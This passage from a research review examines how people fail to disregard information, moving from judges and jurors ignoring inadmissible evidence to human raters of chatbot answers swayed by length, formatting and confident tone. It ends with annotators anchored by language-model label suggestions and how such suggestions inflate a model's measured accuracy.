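| Driver had insurance; judge upheld an objection | $33,000 | $37,000 | $46,000 | 3.25 |
| Bad report; "I probably shouldn't have told you" | 9.33 | 6.58 | 6.71 | 0.95 |
| Bad report; it was about someone else | 9.33 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 0.45 |
| Wiretap; no warrant | 24% guilty | 79% guilty | 55% guilty | 0.56 |
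| Wiretap; recording inaudible | 24% guilty | 79% guilty | 24% guilty | 0 |

The insurance result is too imprecise to show how far an instruction can backfire. The share of 3.25 comes from dividing by a difference of only $4,000, and the 30 juries were split among three groups. The share of 0.56 for the wiretap may be too low because the judge had allowed the recording over the defendant's objection, and Steblay and colleagues found that jurors give extra weight to evidence admitted over an objection. Without the objection, fewer than 79 per cent might have convicted, and the 55 per cent would then represent a larger share of the effect.

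### Why the information continues to matter

One of several explanations Wistrich and colleagues offer is that information changes how people interpret everything else. In a 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing someone, beginning with "intelligent" and ending with "envious", or the same list in reverse. People who heard "intelligent" first tended to think of an able person with some faults and took words such as "critical" in a good sense, while those who heard "envious" first took the same words in a bad sense.

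Something similar could have happened in the contract case. A waitress testified that she thought she had heard the consultant and the studio's owner discuss the credit over breakfast. A judge who has read his admission on the tape is likely to conclude that the waitress misheard. If the judge leaves the tape out of her reasoning, she may still think the waitress is unreliable because of the tape, without realising it.

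People can also keep believing a conclusion after they learn that the evidence for it was false. Lee Ross and colleagues (1975) asked students to pick out genuine suicide notes from a set, then told them they had done well or badly. The researchers later revealed that every note was fake and the scores meant nothing, but students who had received good scores still expected to do better on a real test than those who had received bad ones. Many had already explained their success to themselves. For example, one thought she was good at the task because she enjoyed the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who had killed herself.

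An instruction to disregard evidence may also draw attention to it. When Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1987) asked students not to think of a white bear, the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. Wegner proposed that people have to keep a forbidden thought in mind to check that they are avoiding it. Jurors may also resent being told what to think about and give the evidence more weight to assert their independence, which psychologists call reactance. Either effect, or chance, could explain the larger awards in the insurance experiment.

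Finally, jurors may think it right to use evidence they were told to disregard. A juror who believes that a defendant confessed to murder on the phone may be unwilling to acquit him just because the police had no warrant.

### Inability and unwillingness

A juror is unable to disregard evidence if she tries and it still influences her, and unwilling if she could disregard it but chooses not to. Sandberg and colleagues say that the difference is irrelevant in legal practice, since the defendant suffers either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because giving an unwilling juror a good reason may persuade her, but if she is unable, the only reliable remedy may be not to show her the evidence.

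*Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* (Cope, 1988) describes two studies which found that jurors could not disregard evidence even when they were willing to. But jurors' own reports of willingness are weak evidence, because a juror who has decided to ignore the judge has a reason to hide it. A stronger test of inability uses information that nobody would want to rely on. Students had no reason to hold a bad report against a teaching assistant once they learned that it was about someone else, but 45 per cent of its effect remained. Some students may have doubted the retraction, but that explanation is less plausible for the suicide-note study, because the researchers admitted that they had made up the scores.

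The wiretap experiment is better evidence that people are unwilling to disregard what they read. Both groups told to disregard the call had read the same remarks, so if people could not undo the effect of reading them, both should have convicted more often than the control group. Only those who thought the recording was accurate but illegal did so. However, the reason for excluding the call also changed how much the remarks were worth as evidence. People may find a believable confession harder to put out of their minds than a doubtful one, even when they try equally hard, so the result suggests but does not prove that some people were unwilling.

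Wistrich and colleagues think that most of their results arose because judges were unable, not unwilling, to disregard the information. Their main argument is that judges who could ignore the settlement demands are unlikely to have chosen, out of a sense of justice, to award less after the low demand and more after the high one. I find this more plausible than they do. A judge might reasonably think that a man who would have settled for $175,000 does not need $1.4 million, and Wistrich and colleagues concede that a demand may indicate how much harm he suffered. Unwillingness could also explain the longer sentences, since some judges may have felt that a man who helped make drugs that a 15-year-old tested deserved more than the minimum.

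The confession case makes a general inability to disregard evidence unlikely. But the judges could have declined to convict the man while still believing he was guilty. Fleming, Wegener and Petty (1999), a study of mock jurors cited by Wistrich and colleagues, found signs that people can change their votes without changing their private views. A yes-or-no verdict can hide this difference, but a rating of how likely the defendant was to be guilty might reveal it.

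### From excluded evidence to AI ratings

The judges had training, years of practice and a duty to be impartial, and in several cases they had excluded the information themselves, but it still influenced many of their decisions. A company that hires experienced specialists to rate a chatbot's medical or legal answers therefore cannot assume they can ignore a suggested score. However, the judges were deciding invented cases for a questionnaire and might try harder with a real defendant. Paid raters do work that has real consequences, but they may have only a minute or two for each answer.

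Unwillingness to disregard information is a less likely explanation for raters than for judges and jurors, because courts often exclude evidence that is true and relevant. For example, courts protect conversations between lawyers and clients so that clients will speak freely, even if hearing those conversations could help a judge reach a more accurate verdict. A rater has no comparable reason to use an item's ID number. If the number still affects her score after a warning, she probably hasn't noticed the influence or doesn't know how to remove it.

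A score suggested by a language model is more like the wiretap, because it may well be right. A rater who trusts the model may think she is doing a better job by taking its score into account. But if the managers want to use her ratings to measure the model's accuracy, each score she borrows makes the model look more accurate than it is. They could explain this to her, but the need for independent ratings is a procedural reason, like the missing warrant, and more than half of the wiretap's effect remained when the judge cited the missing warrant. Telling her the suggestions are unreliable might work better, but only if she believes it, and it might not be true.

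## What people say they value in chatbot answers and what their ratings reward

Every answer has some length, layout and tone, so these features can't be kept from a rater the way a court can keep a settlement demand from a judge. To find out how much they matter, researchers usually compare long answers with short ones, or confident answers with hesitant ones, but those answers tend to differ in other ways too. A long answer may get a high score because it is thorough or only because it looks thorough, and the rater has something to correct only in the second case.

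Chen and colleagues compared what people say they value with what their ratings reward, using a public dataset called PRISM. In late 2023, participants rated on sliders from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that a language model's answers were factual, safe, creative and so on. The analysis covers seven of these attributes and 1,396 people living in 35 countries. Helpfulness had the highest mean rating, 89.6, and reflecting the participant's own values had the lowest, 54.2. The survey had no questions about length, formatting or refusals to answer.

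Each participant then had about six conversations with chatbots. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these answers, from 21 models.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues compared each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Suppose one participant asks for a recipe and gives the answers an average of 80, while another asks about abortion and gives an average of 40. Recipes may need longer answers, and the first participant may be more generous. Pooling their scores would confuse both differences with the effect of length. But if the longest answer to a prompt tends to score above that prompt's average, neither the question nor the participant's generosity can explain why.

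They also controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Without the first control, length might have seemed to matter only because the best models wrote the longest answers.

They measured 12 features of each answer. Seven were rough stand-ins for the attributes in the survey, and the survey left out the other five. For some of these features, the table shows how much ratings changed, on average, when the feature increased by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

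| Feature of the answer | Related attribute in the survey | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Few cut-offs, repetitions or invented replies | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safe | +0.05 |
| Numbers and names | Factual and informative | −0.51 |
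| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, an increase of 5.56 points. That is modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers to a prompt. But the five features missing from the survey together explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did.

The 5.56-point estimate does not isolate the influence of length, because longer answers have room for more facts and arguments, and counting numbers and names is too crude a way to control for that content. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Those perceptions may have been accurate, or participants may have mistaken length for substance.

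The association between length and ratings was weaker later in the conversations, when participants rated pairs of answers from a single model. There, one standard deviation of length was associated with only 1.84 more points. Other datasets show similar or weaker patterns. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people slightly favoured the longer of two answers, and did so a little more than automated judges. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a modest preference for longer answers, but finds that refusals made little difference to which answer people chose.

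### Where self-reports matched the ratings

The main planned test of self-report found almost no link between what people said they valued and what their ratings rewarded. If people know what they value, those who put factuality above other attributes should reward factual content more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this for all seven attributes using the stand-ins. When someone ranked an attribute one standard deviation higher, measured across their own seven answers, the weight they gave its stand-in was 0.09 points higher on average, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.08 to 0.25.

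This may be because the features measured were poor proxies for the qualities people said they valued. The density of numbers and names had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was, so someone who cares about factuality has no particular reason to rate an answer higher for containing more of them.

The researchers therefore also measured the attributes using other participants' ratings. After each conversation, people had rated their favourite opening answer on the same seven attributes. The researchers averaged those ratings to give each model a profile, such as how factual people found it. Participants who prioritised an attribute did give higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. With this measure, the same one-step increase in priority raised the weight by 0.93 points. When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the average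 was −0.06, so people were not just favouring models that were good at everything.

This is evidence that people's stated priorities help predict what they reward. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the others (the average correlation was 0.92), and because the profiles describe only answers that someone had already chosen as best.

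After each conversation, participants could comment on it, and the researchers searched these comments for requests for shorter or longer answers. About 7 per cent of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24 per cent asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. The link held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants were not simply describing ratings they had just given.

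The estimates suggest that someone who asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations would give length about 1.2 points less weight. The average weight is 5.56, so she would probably still rate longer answers higher, but by a smaller margin than other people would. We can correctly infer from her request that length affects her ratings less than it affects other people's, but not that it has no effect.

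Requests did not predict how much weight people gave length in the same conversation. One possible reason is that people often comment on the answer they liked best. A participant might give the longest answer her highest score and then complain that it was too long. The search for requests was also imperfect. A person who checked a sample of the comments agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the search had found, and estimated that it had missed around four-fifths of all requests. Chen and colleagues added this analysis after writing their plan and treat it as exploratory.

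### Why PRISM does not test denials

PRISM did not ask participants whether length affected their ratings, so none of them denied that it did. A participant who rates factuality at 95 and then gives long answers high scores has not contradicted herself. She may have found the long answers more factual, and some of them probably were.

Some participants could have truthfully denied favouring length. The weight people gave it varied a good deal, averaging 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17 (both in units of each person's own spread of ratings). If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people gave length no weight or preferred shorter answers. But six conversations are far too few to identify these people or check one person's denial. When the researchers split each person's conversations in two and estimated the weight from each half, the two estimates had almost no correlation.

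The reasons people gave for their choices help explain how an honest report can miss a cue such as length. Participants rated how much each attribute had mattered when they chose their favourite answer. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer had done on that attribute, and were almost unrelated to the answer's length. Someone who says she chose an answer because it was informative is probably right about her impression, but may not know what caused it.

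*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a natural experiment on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to show a new answer as the model wrote it or a stored answer all at once. For 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won 57 per cent of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared all at once.

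Visitors could also attach a description to their vote, such as "complete" or "incorrect". When the same text appeared all at once, they called it less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect. Like the shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings, they cited quality, though only the delivery differed. But these voters did not deny that the delivery had affected them. Some may also have skimmed text that appeared all at once, and so sincerely reported finding less in it.

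The PRISM results may not carry over to current chatbots. The models date from 2023, a length limit cut off about one in eight answers mid-sentence, and the median answer was only 57 words long. Extra words are more likely to be useful when answers are that short.

### Lawyers and the longer answer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested length with much longer documents and more expert raters. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply to the other side's arguments. For each task, they instructed the model to write at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. Fifty-one practising lawyers then assessed the answers.

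Lawyers comparing two answers preferred the higher-level one 66.9 per cent of the time. But the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers might have recognised better legal work or favoured the longer answer.

To find out, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the intermediate one that was longer than the excellent answer by the same amount that the old version had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the new ones.

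| Comparison | Judgements | Preferred the excellent answer when it was longer | Preferred the excellent answer when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The drop of 26.7 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval of 11.3 to 41.1. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers used a simple model. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

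before = 50 + quality + length = 70.3

after = 50 + quality − length = 43.7

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so length accounts for about 66 per cent of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance (interval about 44 to 94 per cent).

Yang and colleagues do not call this 66 per cent a length bias. In adding 2,000 words, the model may have covered an exception or a counterargument that the old intermediate answer left out, and a lawyer who preferred the new version for that reason was rewarding better work. The model may instead have added padding. Some lawyers would then have marked the answer down, and the result would understate how much they liked length for its own sake. The experiment shows that lengthening the weaker answer, along with whatever else changed, was enough to reverse the lawyers' overall preference, but it doesn't show how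 many of those preferences were mistakes.

Lawyers' original preferences were not noticeably stronger when the gap in length was larger. They chose the higher-level answer 64.0 per cent of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7 per cent when it was largest. If length influenced them, the size of the gap seems to have mattered little.

### Padding, lists and useful detail

A cleaner test would add words without adding content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, lists, technical jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer back into a plain one, so that any general change in style from rewriting would affect both versions and cancel out. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

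On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. The correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for reward models trained on human preferences. This is evidence against the idea that raters simply like longer and fancier answers. Reward models seem to amplify a weak pattern in human choices.

The result depends on how the exaggerated versions read. In one example, a 10-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words and gains the phrase "muscular fortification". Raters can dislike padding this obvious and still give too much credit to length in a fluent answer where padding is hard to tell from detail.

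Lists were an exception to the average. The reward models strongly preferred answers rewritten as lists, and people agreed with them in about 85 per cent of cases. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5 per cent of the time when the other answer had none. Formatting can therefore change human ratings even when a rewrite tries to keep the content the same. Whether that is a bias depends on the task, because a list makes instructions easier to follow but can break up an argument.

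### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters disagree about what length and formatting make an answer better. The effect of tone is easier to check, because a false statement is false however confidently it is worded. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used this to test whether raters miss more mistakes in assertive answers.

The researchers gave five language models of the time hidden instructions to write in one of four styles: cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple, or complex. Separate groups of online workers then rated the answers' overall quality, marked the types of error, and rated the answers' assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions might have changed the number of real errors, the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

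The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language did not significantly affect how many factual errors the workers reported.

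The researchers' own checks are the weakest part of this evidence. They knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, so the remaining cautious answers may have come from easier questions. They report that including the refusals did not change their conclusions much.

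Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence that assertiveness sways raters than the errors they missed, because people and models may have more reason to sound sure when their answers are good.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found the same association on a larger scale, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They had a language model mark which answer in each pair was more confident, more verbose and so on, then measured how far those marks agreed with people's votes. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and confident statements 0.10. Admitting uncertainty scored −0.05. If one answer had been clearly more confident in every pair, a score of 0.10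 would mean voters chose the more confident answer 55 per cent of the time.

These are correlations, and voters also favoured answers that were more factually correct (0.11), so some of the confident answers may have deserved to win. In another dataset, Findeis and colleagues found that experts favoured verbose answers slightly less than non-experts did (0.30 and 0.32, compared with 0.37). Expertise may reduce the preference for length, but these experts, like the lawyers, still favoured longer answers.

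### Guidelines that tell raters what to ignore

The obvious remedy is to instruct raters, in the rating guidelines, to disregard length, formatting and confident tone. A limited search of research preprints found no experiment that gave such an instruction to only some raters, chosen at random. Published tests may exist elsewhere, but there is no good basis yet for estimating how much of these cues' effect the instruction removes.

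Some projects draw raters' attention to length. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) include a separate scale for verbosity, from 1 for the most concise answer possible to 5 for one that is particularly long given the request. An answer can score 5 whether it is repetitive or full of insight. Scoring length separately may help raters notice it and distinguish it from quality, but it could equally make length more prominent in their minds.

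Hosking and colleagues' first experiment comes close to testing an instruction to disregard something. They asked workers to mark factual errors regardless of what the user had requested. For some answers, they secretly showed the wrong request, so a correct answer about one subject appeared under a question about another. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but despite the instruction they also marked them as less factual. The researchers suspected that people had formed a poor impression of the answer and let it affect their other ratings, as students did with the cold lecturer's accent. The instruction did not remove the influence but may have reduced it, as nobody rated these answers without the instruction for comparison.

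They thought that precise instructions, several examples and trained raters might partly solve the problem, but did not test this. They did compare people who had seen the list of error types with people who had not, and found a priming effect. Raters can learn from such a list what to look for, but those who look harder for factual errors may still miss the ones in a confident answer.

JudgmentBench also provides evidence about guidelines, because it compares two ways of judging. Lawyers alternated from task to task between choosing the better of two answers and scoring answers against detailed criteria, starting with a randomly selected method. The higher-level answer got the better score only 54.2 per cent of the time when they used the criteria, compared with 66.9 per cent when they chose between answers. Since the higher-level answer was nearly always longer, the criteria also cut the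 lawyers' tendency to favour longer answers from about 17 percentage points above chance to about 4.

If the lawyers had been favouring length for its own sake, the criteria removed most of the problem, but if the longer answers really were better, the criteria made the lawyers worse at recognising good work. Yang and colleagues lean towards the second view and suggest that experienced lawyers notice strengths that are hard to list in advance, but they accept that they can't tell from their results. The same uncertainty would apply to a guideline against rewarding length.

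Confident tone would make a better test, because researchers can plant errors in the answers and count how many of those errors raters miss. Each answer would need a hesitant and a confident version with the same errors, and a random half of the raters would get a guideline telling them to ignore tone. Suppose that raters without the guideline miss 30 per cent of the errors in hesitant answers and 42 per cent in confident ones, a gap of 12 points. If raters with the guideline miss 30 and 36 per cent, it has removed half the influence of tone. If the guideline instead makes raters more suspicious of all answers, so that they miss 25 and 37 per cent, they will catch more errors, but tone will influence them as much as before.

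## Annotators who review labels suggested by a language model

Researchers can hide a language model's suggested label from raters, but they cannot remove an answer's length or tone. Many projects now ask people to accept or change suggested labels instead of choosing their own. The influence of these suggestions matters because a project can then report that a person approved every label, which readers may take to mean that a person judged every item independently.

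### One labelling task, four versions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared the two ways of working in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. (They give 350 annotators in the published abstract.) The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York in 2022, in which people discussed the help they had found during the pandemic and their decisions about vaccination. Annotators recruited through Prolific could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

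Each annotator worked under only one condition. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw labels from the language model GPT-4 listed below the excerpt, after the words "Suggested tags:". A third group saw them after "Suggested tags from AI:". A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the options.

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also chosen.

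| Annotators who had to choose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen without suggestions | Share chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Unanimous agreement was most common with highlighting, at 38 per cent. When a further group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, majorities of annotators chose 65 per cent of them.

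Majorities in the control group included 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels, while majorities who had seen the suggestions included between 81 and 87 per cent. Seeing the suggestions therefore led majorities to accept about 68 to 78 per cent of the labels they would otherwise have left out. Majority voting offered little protection, because all five people had seen the same list.

The suggestions could also lead a researcher who counts the labels to quite different conclusions about how important evidence was to the speakers. Without suggestions, annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to only 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. When GPT-4's labels were listed below the text, annotators applied it to 19, the same number as "Getting back to normal".

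### What disclosure changed, and what nobody asked

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little visible difference to how often they accepted them. At the majority threshold, uptake was between 81 and 87 per cent in all three formats, so disclosure changed it by at most 6 points. Annotators also rated the suggestions about equally helpful with and without disclosure. However, Schroeder and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether disclosure affected uptake, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. Some people who saw only "Suggested tags:" may have guessed that a machine wrote them, while others may have assumed that the researchers did.

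Disclosure is also much weaker than a warning. Annotators learn where the suggestions came from, but not that the suggestions might be wrong or might sway them, and an annotator who trusts AI could treat the disclosure as a recommendation.

Nobody asked the annotators whether the suggestions had influenced them, or told them to ignore the suggestions. They were asked to rate how helpful and accurate the suggestions were, and their ratings averaged 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2, so an annotator who accepted a label because she found it convincing was using it much as the task invited her to. The experiment therefore gives no examples of false denials or failed instructions. To calculate a residual share, the researchers would also have needed a group that saw the same suggestions and was told to disregard them.

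The suggestions did not save time, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions, compared with 78 seconds when they saw a plain list, 79 when the list mentioned AI and 66 when the labels were highlighted. But those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may account for the difference.

Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked their basic understanding. Their higher confidence is no evidence that they judged independently, because a suggestion can raise confidence in two ways. One annotator might choose "Employers" herself, see that the model suggested it too, and reasonably feel surer. Another might be undecided until she sees the model's label, adopt it, and feel just as sure because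 the label on her screen matches her answer. Both would report high confidence, but only the first made a judgement independent of the model's.

### Confidence when the suggestion is doubtful

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) did not find that people gained confidence only from good suggestions. That pattern could have made confidence useful for identifying reliable labels. In the study, 124 people in the United States each classified three short news extracts as left, centre or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4's label with either a one-sentence explanation or three bullet points, and classified the extract again.

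GPT-4's label matched the political leaning assigned to the publisher about half the time. Participants' confidence rose by 0.46 points when it matched and 0.45 when it did not. Their agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61 to 72 per cent, but their agreement with the publisher's label stayed at 47 per cent, because nineteen answers changed to match that label and nineteen that had matched it changed away.

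The publisher's label is an imperfect standard, because a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article. Two trained researchers, independently labelling the extracts, agreed with it 90 and 82 per cent of the time. The equal gains and losses show that people moved towards GPT-4 without moving closer to the publisher's labels overall, but moves away from those labels were not necessarily mistakes.

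Participants might have changed some answers because they read the extract twice, and no group reread it without seeing GPT-4's label. But the published figures make rereading an unlikely explanation for most of the changes. Participants changed only 3 of the 228 answers that already agreed with GPT-4, compared with 48 of the 144 that disagreed, and 42 of those 48 moved to GPT-4's label. The extracts on which people disagreed with GPT-4 may have been harder to classify, but difficulty alone does not explain why so many of the changes were to GPT-4's label.

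Longer explanations seemed to persuade more people. When participants' first answers disagreed with GPT-4, they switched to its label in 32 of 76 cases after reading the bullet points and in 10 of 68 after reading the single sentence. GPT-4 generated the two kinds of explanation separately, and its labels differed between them for 8 of the 60 articles. The difference in switching remained when the researchers excluded those articles, but it is based on only 51 changed answers in all.

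Participants also had to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Half of their comments expressed no reaction to it, and many discussed only the article. Someone can leave the AI out of an explanation without denying that it influenced them, so these comments cannot show whether people recognised its influence.

### How a model's score can rise when the model has not changed

Developers often evaluate a model by how closely its labels match people's, so annotators who adopt the model's suggested labels can inflate its score.

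Suppose independent raters label 100 items and agree with a model on 60. Other raters label the same items after seeing the model's labels. They agree with the model on the same 60 and also accept 15 of the 40 labels they would otherwise have rejected. Measured agreement rises to 75 per cent, although the model's labels are the same.

This can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model agrees with the independent raters on 65 items, 5 more than the first. On the 15 items where raters switched to the first model's label, the second model had matched their original label 9 times and the first model's label once. It therefore loses 9 matches and gains 1, and its score falls to 57. The first model now appears to lead by 18 points, although it was 5 points behind on the independent labels.

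Schroeder and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, using its own suggestions.

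The inflation varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score for recognising trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82, but its score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81. For the second label, people and the model already agreed on most excerpts, so the suggestions could change the result less.

GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 score of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators. Labels that people reviewed with GPT-4's help might therefore also favour Llama, even though those people never saw Llama's answers. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) similarly cautions that using a model to find and correct mistakes in test data makes the data more valid but may favour models that resemble the one used.

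### Who caught the wrong suggestions

People could reasonably disagree about the right label in the conversation and news tasks, but Beck, Eckman and colleagues used a task with definite answers in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong and could choose the kinds of error.

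Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants could win a £0.75 bonus. They measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

Requiring people to enter a correct figure made them reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent against 66, P = 0.028), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the other conditions and participants' characteristics. Teams that mainly want to catch errors may still prefer to have a different person enter the correction, as Beck and colleagues suggest.

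The bonus had no meaningful effect, as with the dinner prize in the 1996 anchoring experiments. It may have been too small or too hard to win to change how people worked. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already doing their best, in which case more money could not help them understand a difficult table.

Participants' attitudes to AI made more difference. Some had completed a survey of these attitudes a week earlier, and the more sceptical among them caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Sceptics may have differed in other ways that explain this, although the pattern remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

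Scepticism also had an unusual advantage in this experiment because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected every suggestion without reading the tables would have scored 57 per cent. The same distrust might lower accuracy in a project where the model is usually right. Suppose a trusting rater accepts 40 per cent of wrong suggestions and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, while a sceptic accepts 30 per cent of wrong suggestions and rejects 25 per cent of correct ones. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is more accurate, with 72 per cent correct compared with 69. If one in ten is wrong, the trusting rater is more accurate, with 78 per cent correct compared with 74.5.

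How often participants caught errors also depended on the type of error. They caught 82 per cent of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent when they had to apply the rules about which emissions to count. Some participants would probably have made the same mistake without a suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not separate errors caused by the suggestions from those caused by the difficulty of the tables.

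### When a suggestion improves the label

A rater who changes her label after seeing a model's suggestion may be correcting her own mistake. In the New York task, annotators had to consider 20 possible labels for every excerpt and could easily have overlooked one that fitted. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes such omissions in a project where annotators labelled what a text revealed about its writer before they saw the model's labels. In several cases the model found evidence they had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which it treated as a sign that the writer was vegetarian.

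Higher agreement after review can also mean that the original labels were too narrow. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) evaluated models that link names in a text to the things they refer to. The models scored much higher when people checked whether their answers were acceptable than when the answers had to match labels made in advance. The people checking also often approved the models' labels more readily than the earlier human ones, which a general tendency to approve anything plausible cannot easily explain.

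Suggestions can also save experts time. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts adopted 60 per cent of the details a model had extracted from texts, and that extraction took 25 per cent less time. The adoption rate does not measure influence, since the experts might have found many of the same details themselves. Suggestions do not always help. In an experiment with 66 beginners, *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency* (2018) found no significant benefit from suggestions that were right only 10 per cent of the time.

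A study can distinguish improvement from anchoring only if its labels can be checked independently. It should randomly assign each item no suggestion, a correct one or a wrong one. Compared with no suggestion, correct suggestions help if they raise annotators' accuracy, and if wrong ones lower it, annotators are accepting errors they would not otherwise have made. Both can happen in the same study, and the combined effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right.

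On a hypothetical yes-or-no task, raters are right 70 per cent of the time without help. A correct suggestion raises their accuracy to 85 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to 55 per cent.

| Model's true accuracy | Accuracy of raters who see its labels | Agreement with the model, labels hidden | Agreement with the model, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 46% | 61% |
| 60% | 73% | 54% | 69% |
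| 80% | 79% | 62% | 77% |

The suggestions improve people's labels if the model is right more than half the time. But they add 15 points to measured agreement however accurate the model is, so a rise in agreement cannot show whether the labels have improved. With a model that is 60 per cent accurate, the suggestions make raters' labels slightly better but the model's score 9 points too high. With one that is 80 per cent accurate, the inflated score happens to be closer to the truth than the score from raters who work without suggestions, because those raters' mistakes make the model look worse than it is.

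This separation can't be made from any one of the three main experiments. Schroeder and colleagues had a group without suggestions but no independent standard for the right labels. Beck and colleagues used a task with definite answers but had no group without suggestions. Wang and colleagues recorded each person's answer before and after the suggestion, but they did not assign correct and wrong suggestions at random. Even before seeing the suggestions, participants did much worse on the extracts that GPT-4 got wrong.

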